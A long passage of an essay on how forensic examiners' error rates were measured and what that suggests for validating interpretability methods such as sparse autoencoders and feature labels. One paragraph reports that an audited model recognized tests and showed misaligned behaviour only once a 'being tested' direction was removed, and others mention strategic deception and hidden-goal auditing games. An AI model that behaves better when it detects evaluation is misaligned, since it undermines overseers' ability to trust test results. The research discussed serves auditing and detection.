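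In *United States v. Hidalgo* (2002), Judge Martone adopted the same compromise with better evidence. Moshe Kam, an engineering professor, had asked more than 100 examiners and 41 laypeople to find the writers of six documents in a set of 24 samples. The two groups made correct matches at about the same rate, but the false-positive rate was 38.3% for laypeople and 6.5% for examiners. Saks objected that examiners had their livelihoods to protect, while laypeople had no reason to be careful. In another study, Kam divided laypeople among four payment schemes and found no significant difference between the groups, though a small payment is a much weaker incentive than keeping one's job.

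Martone accepted that examiners were more skilled than laypeople, but he barred them from naming the writer because nobody had proved that everyone's handwriting is unique. Oddly, he relied on Kam's scores to admit descriptions of similarities, although Kam had scored examiners' conclusions about who wrote what, not those descriptions. Proof of uniqueness would not have shown that examiners can identify the writer either, because two people's handwriting can differ in ways that no examiner would notice in a short note. The relevant evidence is how often examiners are right about samples like the ones in the case.

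Description can also mislead, because someone has to choose what to describe. An examiner who points out eight similarities and omits four differences has led the jury to a conclusion without stating it. Similarly, if an interpretability analyst picks and publishes ten passages on which a feature is active and leaves readers to label it, the readers' label depends on the analyst's judgment.

Trial judges disagreed about whether to admit handwriting testimony. Martone found nine district court rulings on handwriting examiners since *Kumho*. Two admitted the testimony in full, four excluded it, and three allowed examiners to describe only similarities and differences. In *United States v. Saelee* (2001), the federal district court in Alaska excluded even the similarities. The writing in that case consisted of address labels, which gave the examiner little to compare. In *United States v. Prime*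 (2002), Judge Lasnik admitted all the testimony, including opinions on who wrote the documents. He argued that a lack of scientific data should not by itself exclude a technique that police and courts had used for more than a century, and he noted that the judges had reached these different results after hearing much of the same evidence.

In 2016 Judge Rakoff, who sat on the same New York court as McKenna, excluded a handwriting expert's opinion about a disputed signature. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Judge Rakoff Rejects Handwriting Expert Under FRE 702*, he found that the method still lacked adequate testing, peer review and internal standards.

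### One judge's two rulings on fingerprints

Fingerprint examiners had a much stronger reputation and followed a method called ACE-V. The examiner analyzes the print from the crime scene, compares it with a print from a known person, and evaluates whether the same finger made both. A second examiner then verifies the result. On January 7, 2002, in a drug and murder case in Philadelphia, Pollak ruled that ACE-V had not been adequately tested, that its error rate was unknown, and that the evaluation step was subjective. Like Gertner, he let examiners show the jury similarities and differences but not declare a match, though he reversed that decision on March 13.

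In between, the government had presented the results of the FBI's annual proficiency tests. FBI examiners had taken 447 tests from 1995 to 2001 and made four errors, a rate of just under 1%. Three were missed matches, and the fourth was a false match, which the FBI attributed to someone writing down the wrong answer.

The defense called Allan Bayle, who had spent 25 years as a fingerprint examiner at New Scotland Yard. He testified that the test prints were much clearer than prints from real crime scenes, and that too few were impossible to identify. If he gave the tests to his own experts, he said, "they'd fall about laughing." Two other witnesses knew little about fingerprints but a great deal about laboratory quality and skills testing. They saw the near-perfect scores as a warning sign, and they could not tell whether the test takers had been free to consult one another. One of them,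 the psychologist Ralph Haber, added that "verification" should be called "ratification" if the second examiner already knows the first one's answer.

Pollak agreed about the tests, writing that the examiners "got very high proficiency grades, but the tests they took did not." A test that almost everyone passes cannot separate strong examiners from weak ones, and results on clear prints don't show how well examiners do on smudged ones. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General later reported that in 2002 the FBI's fingerprint unit had stopped relying on tests it designed itself. An easy test could mislead people about interpretability analysts in the same way, for example if it covered only features with one obvious meaning.

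Pollak still held in March that nobody had tested ACE-V in the way *Daubert* called for. He changed his mind mainly about standards. Britain had recently dropped its rule that two prints must share at least 16 features, so English and FBI practice now largely agreed. He also pointed out that courts admit many expert opinions that are partly subjective. He thought keeping examiners out until researchers had done the studies would "make the best the enemy of the good." The defense had also produced no example of an FBI examiner's false match.

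The absence of known errors was weak evidence of accuracy because examiners often never learned how their cases ended. In 2004, for example, an FBI examiner matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and two colleagues confirmed the match. The FBI withdrew the identification after Spanish police traced the print to another man.

### A century of acceptance

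Judges disagreed most directly in *United States v. Crisp* (2003), an appeal by a man convicted of robbing a bank in North Carolina. Prosecutors had used a palm print and the handwriting on a note to tie him to the crime. Judge King, writing for the majority, upheld both kinds of testimony because experts and courts had long accepted them. The fingerprint examiner had testified that errors were negligible, and King held that the trial judge could believe her, although no second examiner had checked her work. He wrote that the same analysis applied equally to handwriting.

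Judge Michael dissented. He argued that *Daubert* had replaced the old test of general acceptance, and that the acceptance of fingerprints was poorly founded because early courts had admitted them with little scrutiny and later courts had cited the early ones. He pointed out that courts had once accepted the Bertillon system too, which identified people by measuring their bones and ears. Police gave it up because it was slow and hard to teach, and nobody had ever shown that fingerprints were more reliable.

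Michael also cited a 1995 commercial test on which fewer than half of the fingerprint examiners got every answer right, and a similar 1998 test on which fewer than 60% did. He called these results close to chance, which is unfair to the examiners. Someone who is right about each print 90% of the time will get a perfect score on a seven-print test only about 48% of the time. But the results show that the FBI's near-perfect record was not typical of the profession.

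Michael's stronger argument was that the government had the burden of proof. He said it had had ten years since *Daubert* to show that the examiners were reliable and had not done so. King, for the majority, instead asked Crisp for a reason to doubt them. Michael was right under Rule 702, which puts the burden on the side offering the expert. The majority's approach also removed any pressure to run the tests, because a defendant can't cite a record of failure in a field nobody has tested.

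### How researchers finally measured examiners

Large known-answer studies of fingerprint examiners did not appear until around 2010. Ideally, each item in such a study compares a single sample of unknown origin with a single sample from a known source, according to *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*.

The FBI Laboratory and Noblis, a nonprofit research organization, published the first large study of this kind in 2011. They gave 169 fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs each, drawn from a pool of 744. An examiner could declare a match, exclude the person as the source, or call the comparison inconclusive. Five examiners made false matches, for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Examiners wrongly excluded the true source much more often, 7.5% of the time, and 85% of them did so at least once. The researchers compared different participants'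 judgments of the same pairs and found that an independent second opinion would have caught every false match. That benefit depends on the second examiner not knowing the first one's answer, and Haber's complaint was that in practice verifiers do know it.

To measure consistency, the same team gave 72 of the examiners 25 pairs they had judged about seven months earlier (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*). The examiners repeated 89.1% of their matches and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became inconclusive. They repeated none of the four false matches included in the retest, but they repeated 30% of the wrong exclusions. So the false matches look more like lapses than habits, while some of the wrong exclusions came from something stable in the print or in the examiner's approach.

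Later work on palm prints found a similar pattern. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* reports that 226 examiners made 12,279 decisions, with a false-positive rate of 0.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.5%. It concludes that examiners set their thresholds to avoid false matches, even though this means missing more true ones. This makes sense when a false match can send an innocent person to prison. An analyst who searches a model for signs of deception may need the opposite preference, because missing them could be the worse mistake.

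Handwriting examiners did less well. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) reported the largest study of them up to that time, with 86 practicing examiners and 180 sets of samples. The false-positive rate was 3.1% and the false-negative rate was 1.1%. The false-positive rate was 8.7% when the two writers were twins and 2.5% for other pairs. Examiners with less than two years of formal training gave definite answers more often than the others, so they got more right but also made more errors.

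The fingerprint and handwriting figures are not strictly comparable because the materials differed. Still, a false-positive rate of 3.1% is much higher than 0.1%, and King had treated the two fields as equally dependable because courts had long accepted both. The result for twins also shows why the task at hand matters, since an examiner's average over all writers would be misleading in a case where the other suspect is the defendant's twin.

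### What to do with inconclusive answers

An examiner who always answered "inconclusive" would make no errors but would be of no use. Any published error rate therefore depends on how researchers count these answers. In the handwriting study, examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples from different writers and wrongly concluded in 114 of them (3.1%) that one person had written both. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that this rate includes inconclusive answers in the total, which in effect counts them as correct. His figures imply that 547 of the 3,713 decisions were inconclusive.

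| Treatment of the 547 inconclusive answers | Calculation | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| In the total, but not as errors | 114 / 3,713 | 3.1% |
| Left out entirely | 114 / 3,166 | 3.6% |
| All counted as errors | 661 / 3,713 | 17.8% |

The last line is an upper limit on the examiners' real error rate, since some samples contain too little writing for anyone to judge. The real rate depends on how many of the 547 comparisons a competent examiner could have resolved, which can't be determined from the count alone. In *Reply to Kukucka* (2022), Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues answered that their rates of true positives and true negatives don't count inconclusive responses as correct, and that the rate Kukucka prefers is one of several they had reported.

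They also disagreed about hedged answers. Examiners could say that someone had "probably" written a sample, but the study counted only definite wrong answers as errors. Hicklin and colleagues replied that examiners use the different levels to convey different strengths of evidence. That is a good reason to report definite and probable mistakes separately, but not to leave the probable ones out of the headline figure, because a jury that hears "he probably wrote it" about an innocent man is also misled.

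The chance that a declared match is wrong depends on how often police bring in the right person, as well as on these rates. Suppose examiners identify the true writer half the time and wrongly identify an innocent person 3.1% of the time. If 50 of 100 suspects wrote the note in their case, examiners will make 25 correct matches and about 1.6 false ones, so about 6% of their matches will be wrong. If only 10 did, examiners will make 5 correct matches and about 2.8 false ones, so more than a third of their matches will be wrong. The same arithmetic applies to an analyst who looks through thousands of features for a few that relate to deception.

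### When the examiner knows the expected answer

The examiners in these studies did not know which answer anyone wanted, but examiners in real cases often do. In *Goodbye to All That, or a Fool's Errand*, Risinger (2007) recalls a 1978 case in which investigators suspected a teenager of forging endorsements on paychecks. The teenager's lawyer, Denbeaux, offered handwriting samples on the condition that the examiner also receive samples from similar people, all coded to hide which came from the suspect. A lawyer on the investigation thought this was reasonable, but the examiner refused to work that way.

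In his *Crisp* dissent, Michael described a more troubling case from a 2002 article by Risinger and others on how expectation affects forensic examiners. The FBI had matched two crime-scene prints to a defendant and sent them to all fifty state crime laboratories. Seven laboratories could not conclusively match one of the prints, and five could not match the other. The FBI then sent these laboratories copies of the prints with the important points of similarity marked, and they changed their answers to agree with the FBI. The markings may have helped the examiners see real detail that they had missed. But the examiners could also tell from the markings what the FBI had concluded, so their new agreement was not independent evidence that the match was right.

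*Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) tested whether expectations could change examiners' judgments of the same prints. The researchers gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. They arranged for the examiners to hear that it was the pair from the Mayfield case, which implied that the prints did not match. Only one examiner still called it a match. Three said that the prints came from different people, and one could not decide. Five people are too few to estimate how often such reversals happen, and the Mayfield story was an unusually strong hint. But normal variation probably doesn't explain the results, since examiners in the later FBI and Noblis study repeated about nine in ten of their matches without any such hint.

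Even when an examiner sees the same details in a print, expectations can change the answer by changing how much similarity seems enough for a match. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* considers examiners who require less similarity when the rest of the case looks strong. Examiners are badly placed to judge the rest of the case because they hear about it from police and prosecutors. A lower threshold also puts innocent suspects at greater risk and leads jurors to count the same evidence twice. If a confession persuaded the examiner to call a doubtful print a match, the jury will hear about the confession and the match as if each supported the other. The article acknowledges that researchers know little about how examiners set their thresholds in actual cases.

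### From a group's error rate to one examiner

The studies give good evidence that fingerprint examiners are skilled and rarely make false matches when they work without outside hints. The evidence for handwriting examiners is weaker, but Kam's comparison with laypeople suggests that they are skilled too. These findings are about groups of examiners, but a court needs to know about the particular examiner who is testifying.

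Errors are often concentrated among a few examiners. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 examiners made 8,640 difficult comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. About 80% of the examiners made no false matches or false exclusions, and a small number made most of the errors. The group's false-positive rate of 0.656% for bullets therefore overstated the rate for most examiners and greatly understated it for a few.

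Examiners cannot reliably estimate their own accuracy. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes an earlier survey of 183 forensic examiners from several disciplines. Some thought a false positive was impossible, while others put the false positive rate for pattern evidence as high as one in two, and 79% could not name a source for their estimates.

A short test of the individual examiner doesn't help much either. Someone who wrongly declares a match on one in ten pairs from different people still has about a 4% chance of judging 30 such pairs without a mistake. To show with 95% confidence that their false-positive rate is below 1%, an examiner would have to judge about 300 such pairs, as difficult as the evidence in the case, without a false match. A perfect score on an annual proficiency test with a handful of prints or signatures would not have established Harrison's error rate,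 which Gertner asked for in 1999.

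## The arguments for treating interpretability as a craft, a science or engineering

Courts had accepted fingerprint testimony for about a century before anyone measured examiners' errors on a large scale. Interpretability is much younger, and its researchers already disagree about what should count as evidence. Some trust experienced researchers to recognize patterns too intricate to be accidents. Others treat every explanation as a statistical estimate that needs a stated uncertainty. Still others want a method to succeed at a practical task before they trust it.

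### The case for looking closely

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Anthropic researchers Olah and Jermyn defend skilled observation. They point out that sciences often begin with things people see and acquire good measurements later. People discovered cells many decades before cancer researchers counted white blood cells. But most scientists train in mature fields, and their habits may not suit interpretability, where people still dispute whether it makes sense to think of a model in terms of features.

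A mature field can use an experiment to choose between two known hypotheses, because the list of plausible ones is short and probably includes the right one. A physicist in the 1800s who listed explanations for the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics, and no experiment comparing the listed explanations would have added it. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is at that early stage. A single number can help researchers choose between a few hypotheses, but it contains too little information to suggest a new one.

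Single numbers can also mislead. Anscombe's quartet is a set of four datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look completely different on a graph. Olah and Jermyn's own team once tried a new way of training SAEs that improved the summary scores, but the researchers later read the features themselves and saw that the scores had misled them. Olah and Jermyn complain about papers that define a metric, declare that it tracks some interesting property, and then measure it with great care. Error bars show how precisely the researchers measured the metric, but not whether it tracks the property.

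Olah and Jermyn tell real observations from imagined ones by looking for what they call the signal of structure. This is a pattern that cannot be an artifact of the measurement or have come from another source, so it must reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody yet understands what. When Robert Hooke drew cells under his microscope, the pattern was too orderly to be noise and too complex to be a flaw in the lens. It would still have been convincing if he had looked at hundreds of dull slides and never mentioned them. One of Olah and Jermyn's examples from AI is a picture of the weights connecting units that respond to curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. The pattern in the weights is far too complex for chance, although people could still argue about what it means.

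This is an argument by elimination, like Carlson's argument about the tire, and it is only as good as its list of alternatives. Olah and Jermyn warn about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's answer. Some of these maps look highly structured mostly because they reproduce the structure of the original image. The analyst therefore has to consider every possible source of a pattern before crediting the network with it. This is easier for the curve detectors, whose weights exist without any input image, than for a language model's features, which analysts usually label by reading passages of text that have plenty of structure of their own.

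### Readable features in random networks

Analyzing a network that has learned nothing can show how much of the structure comes from the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on several randomized versions. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another was the model before its first training step. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

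For each SAE, the researchers drew 100 features at random. A language model wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that had activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. An analyst could therefore get labels that score well from a network with no learned abilities.

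The labels weren't necessarily wrong. A random network still turns each word into a consistent pattern of numbers, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to one word, and a label naming that word will predict the feature's activity well. But that doesn't show that the model has learned a concept. The label scores didn't reveal a difference between the trained and random models that Heap and colleagues found by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features there are more abstract. In the random models, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

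Earlier results were more favorable to the scores. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which label scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones, and they too found a larger gap in their smallest models. Another study found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the new results but thought the automated labeling process explained part of them. If they are right, the results are weaker evidence against SAEs, but a high label score still doesn't prove a discovery. Heap and colleagues say only that the scores are insufficient evidence, and that SAEs may well capture things that trained models have learned.

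### Random parts in the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized part of the SAE. In some versions, they froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values. In another, they trained the decoder, which holds the features' directions, but kept each direction close to its random starting point. If the usual tests detect whether an SAE has found the model's real features, these versions should score much worse than a fully trained SAE.

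The tests included sparse probing, which picks the one feature that best separates two kinds of text and measures how accurately it sorts them, with 0.5 as the score for guessing. In causal editing, researchers swap some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. These are the results for one SAE design on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, where reconstruction is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

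| SAE version | Reconstruction | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels for the version with the nearly random decoder also scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but the table supports a weaker claim. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each test, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the nearly random one for editing. No single baseline matched the trained SAEs on every test. Across all their models and SAE designs, with three training runs each, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

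The nearly random decoder also had considerable room to learn. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction of length 1 that just meets this limit has a component of length 0.8 along its start and another of length 0.6 (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1) that training can point anywhere perpendicular to the start. That 0.6 is large in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. The encoder was free to learn as well. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68, but with the decoder completely frozen it fell to 0.55.

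Some of the tests may be too blunt to separate good SAEs from bad ones. On a later layer of the same model, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on causal editing. Chanin audited a standard set of SAE tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and found that two should not be used at all and that the others were noisier than researchers had assumed. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method.

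Their other experiment was a known-answer test. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 active at a time, and checked how many an SAE could recover. In the more realistic setup, some features were common and most were rare. All four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while one of the others found 3 of the 3,200. TopK had no such advantage on real activations. Heap and colleagues, using much simpler artificial data, found that a well-tuned SAE could recover nearly every feature. Nobody knows which artificial dataset is more like a real model, so these figures can't be used as an SAE's error rate on a real model. They do show that an SAE can reconstruct activations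 well and still fail to recover most of the true features.

Olah and Jermyn can fairly answer much of this, because label scores and reconstruction scores are the kind of summary statistic they distrust. Someone who read the features from a random Pythia model might have noticed that most respond to single words. But reading would have helped less with the partly random SAEs. When Korznikov and colleagues looked through the best-scoring features from these, they found apparently abstract ones, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". The language model in that experiment was fully trained, so the pattern may well reflect something it had learned. But the reader couldn't tell whether the SAE had found one of the model's own units or whether a largely arbitrary direction had happened to pick up related passages.

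These experiments don't refute the principle behind the signal of structure, because that principle requires the analyst to rule out every other source of the structure. But analysts can't do that just by looking at the passages that activate a feature. They also need a controlled experiment that uses a random network or a random SAE for comparison.

### Explanations as estimates

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis. It found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. With so many spots to test, a few will match by chance, and the researchers had deliberately left out the correction for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, and a deeper one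 that no such correction can fix.

The deeper problem is non-identifiability, which means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Suppose two components of a model, A and B, can each make it answer "Paris" without the other's help. One analyst credits A, another credits B, and a third thinks either is enough. This is what each would predict if someone disabled the components:

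| Disabled | Model's real answer | "A does it" | "B does it" | "Either is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Both | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A only | Paris | Wrong | Paris | Paris |
| B only | Paris | Paris | Wrong | Paris |

An analyst who runs only the experiments in the first two rows cannot choose among the explanations, however many prompts they try. Adding the experiments in the last two rows makes the choice possible here, but a large model has too many components to test every combination. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, and found that many incompatible ones fit.

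*Dead Salmons* proposes that analysts state which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure a wrong answer. The quality of an explanation *e* is then its average error:

error(*e*) = average, over the chosen questions, of the distance between the model's real answer and the answer *e* predicts

The analyst can identify an explanation from the evidence if it alone has the lowest error, but should report all the explanations that tie. Analysts should also state their uncertainty and run the same procedure on randomized networks. This need not take much computation, since with only 20 randomized copies, the chance that the trained network beats them all by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

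Some findings would look different if researchers reported uncertainty. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled the prompts that researchers use to find circuits and got circuits that shared, on average, only 56% of their combined connections. They note that this instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, since some of it may come from having too few prompts or from approximations in the method.

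*Dead Salmons* accepts that each network may contain one true algorithm, but argues that anyone who claims to have found it still needs evidence that singles it out. This holds even if non-identifiability is only a limit on current evidence, as someone who believes in such an algorithm might object. Preferring the simplest explanation helps, but several explanations may be equally simple, such as "A does it" and "B does it".

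The statistical approach still requires craft judgment, because someone has to choose the questions and the candidate explanations. *Dead Salmons* concedes that an analyst could choose them so that a favorite explanation wins, and asks only that the choice be visible to readers. That improves on Carlson, who never said what made a sign of abuse "significant". But Olah and Jermyn's complaint about metrics still applies. Heap's label scores could have had very narrow error bars and still not shown whether the network had learned anything.

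### Success at a task

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, led by Neel Nanda, used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In his introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of that goal "probably dead". The team explained its change of direction late that year in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which argues that researchers fool themselves easily and should test their work on "proxy tasks". These tasks have a checkable result and stand in for some problem that matters for the safety of future AI.

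The team's main cautionary example is its own work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 trying to improve reconstructions while using fewer active features, and learned little about whether SAEs were useful. It learned more by testing a prediction that could fail, that classifiers built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data. Mostly they didn't, and the team cut back its SAE research. It still recommends SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for. In one project, researchers used them to find features that seem to track whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Changing those features made the model invent answers it would otherwise have declined to give, or decline questions it could have answered.

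Google DeepMind also draws on Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0% for misaligned behavior on existing tests. The model had become good at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. They built the most effective direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

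Changing a model's behavior in this way shows that the intervention works, but the label on the direction could still be wrong. If the "being tested" direction also contained something related to misconduct, subtracting the direction could have caused the bad behavior instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened, but lists it as an alternative that researchers must check.

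A task can also be easier than the problem it stands for. The team's example is a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made up of such statements and fail against a model that deceives strategically. Under Kumho Tire, a court would likewise ask whether a method is reliable for the task at hand. Results on a task also need to be compared with a baseline. Causal editing has a checkable result, but an SAE with a nearly random decoder did as well on it as a trained one.

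The best proxy tasks are close to the known-answer tests that fingerprint examiners eventually took. In one that a Google DeepMind team praises, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to find it. But the team notes that a clever text search could solve part of the problem, because the data the colleagues could access included some obviously suspicious training documents.

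Some researchers worry that this emphasis on tasks will crowd out basic science. One commenter on the post pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories before they had them. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the Sonnet work, finds objective tasks useful for checking a finished result but not much help in finding one. Google DeepMind agrees that some researchers should keep following their curiosity, but wants them to set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a test.

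### Finding a hypothesis and vouching for it

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate discovery from vouching for results. Olah and Jermyn are mainly concerned with how a young field finds good hypotheses. *Dead Salmons* explicitly exempts exploratory work from its framework, and Google DeepMind lets researchers follow their curiosity until it is time to validate the result. None of them requires a researcher to justify a hunch before pursuing it. A researcher whose taste leads to a bad hypothesis usually loses only a few weeks.

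*Kumho* applies when an expert asks other people to rely on a conclusion they can't check for themselves. Running his hands over the tire might have been a sensible way for Carlson to decide whether to investigate a suspected defect, but he needed more than that to tell a jury that the tire was defective. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI by examining the consequences of non-unique explanations when a company files one with a regulator instead of publishing it in a paper.

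Skilled observation can sometimes be enough to vouch for a claim, when the claim is only that some structure exists and the audience can see it. Readers can look at the curve-detector weights and notice the pattern without having to trust the analyst, much as Judge Gertner's jurors could compare two samples of handwriting. But if the analyst gives the structure a name, such as "deception", readers have to trust the analyst about the name, because the picture doesn't show it.

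Safety claims are often about absence, for example that a model has no hidden goal or that its deception features stayed inactive, and observation is weakest as evidence for these claims. Hooke needed only one good slide to prove that cells exist, and the dull slides he left out didn't matter. An analyst who reports finding nothing dangerous has no such example to show, so the argument depends on how likely the search was to find the danger if it was there. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, three of the four SAE designs missed more than 90% of the features, most of them rare, and a feature for deliberate deception may well be rare too.

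## Labeling features by hand

A report that a model's deception features stayed inactive can be no more reliable than the labels on those features. Language models now write most labels because an SAE can have hundreds of thousands of features, too many for people to read. But researchers still judge features by hand to check the automatic labels, and the automatic methods copy the steps a person would take.

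### From examples to a label

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE to study how experts judge features. The SAE breaks the activity of one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B into 16,384 features, and feature 13143 is a useful one to follow.

The analyst first gathers texts that activate the feature. A program runs a large collection of text through the model and records how strongly the feature responds to each token. This step requires little judgment once somebody has chosen the collection and decided which examples to look at. Kim and colleagues took 20 examples per feature, five from each of four bands of activation strength. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, starts from only the strongest examples. That is quicker but riskier, because a feature whose strongest examples look consistent can also respond, more weakly, to unrelated things.

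The second step is to look for a pattern, and no written rule helps with this. Feature 13143, for example, responds to "station", "static" and "Stanford". An analyst could look for something these words share in meaning, grammar, spelling or position in the sentence, but cannot tell from the data which to try first. One of the experts in the study said that patterns of spelling and word form were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning.

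Next the analyst proposes a label and must choose how general to make it. Both "words starting with 'sta'" and "words starting with 'st'" fit the three examples. No rule settles this choice either, although further examples may narrow it.

The fourth step is to check the label against weak activations and counterexamples. A label can be too narrow, missing things the feature responds to, or too broad, covering things that leave the feature inactive. Reading activating examples can reveal only that a label is too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that most human studies have the same gap, because they show raters the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits.

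The counterexample for feature 13143 is the word "state", which activates a different feature, 13256, but not 13143. An analyst could read every activating example of 13143 without noticing this, because "state" is absent from those examples. The expert who noticed it was comparing the two features side by side. A written procedure can require counterexamples, but someone still has to think of testing "state".

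Finally, the analyst decides whether the label fits. The expert could have kept it with an exception, "words starting with 'sta', other than 'state'", but instead judged the pair defective and called it incoherent splitting, which Kim and colleagues define as two features dividing a single concept without a clear conceptual boundary. Applying this written definition takes craft judgment about what counts as a conceptual boundary. "State" is a common word with several meanings, so another analyst might think it reasonable for a model to treat it separately. Analysts also have no agreed number of exceptions at which a label stops fitting, just as Carlson had no rule for when a sign of abuse was significant.

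The checking step becomes much more like a method when it involves making a prediction. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people each read labels for 50 features and, for each label, picked which of two texts activated the feature. They averaged 43.67 correct out of 50, where guessing would give 25. This measures accuracy because what activated the feature is recorded independently of anyone's opinion. The task also seems to need little expertise. In *C²R* (2026), three people with high-school-level English predicted activations for 30 features, and their answers matched the language model GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time. But a test like this would expose the problem with feature 13143 only if it included a text containing "state".

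Raters also make mistakes on easy material. Oikarinen and colleagues hired online workers to say whether images showed clear concepts such as a lizard, and the workers were wrong about 13% of the time. As with handwriting matches, such errors matter most when true cases are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 images show a lizard, then at that error rate more than nine in ten of the images a worker marks will not show one. Combining several workers' answers reduces the problem.

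### Three experts and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues wanted to know what human judgment adds to automatic labeling. They gave three researchers an interface that showed each feature's examples, three explanations written by different language models, and automatic scores for each explanation. The first expert had a master's degree and 1.5 years of experience in interpretability, and had led SAE research on search models. The second was a PhD student with three years of experience in interpretability and alignment. The third, also a PhD student, had one year of experience and had published work that used SAE features to find and remove toxicity. All three are junior by the standards of fingerprint examiners, but few people have much longer experience with SAEs.

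After a 30-minute tutorial, each expert spent about two hours assigning features to five categories. They first compared pairs of similar features, then judged whether the explanations fit, and then identified what was wrong with those that didn't. A judgment took between 28 and 65 seconds on average, depending on the expert and the stage. At a minute each, 16,384 features would take one person nearly seven 40-hour weeks. The experts therefore judged a small selection, mostly typical or ambiguous cases that the software picked out, and a classifier trained on their answers labeled the rest.

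In this table, the first number is how many features the expert labeled by hand, and the number in parentheses is the total after the classifier had finished:

| Category | First expert | Second expert | Third expert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Incoherent splitting: two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 26 (57) | 16 (18) | 14 (42) |
| Well explained: the explanations fit the examples | 41 (8,403) | 40 (7,567) | 61 (7,319) |
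| Missed syntax: the explanations omit a pattern in spelling or word form | 3 (70) | 6 (1,187) | 4 (820) |
| Missed context: the explanations omit a shared topic or tone | 2 (731) | 3 (243) | 2 (590) |
| Noisy activation: the examples have no coherent pattern | 16 (7,123) | 20 (7,369) | 25 (7,613) |

All three concluded that about half the features were well explained and that noise was by far the most common failure, but their totals for missed syntax ranged from 70 to 1,187. Each of those totals depends on only three to six hand labels, so one borderline decision could have changed hundreds of automatic labels.

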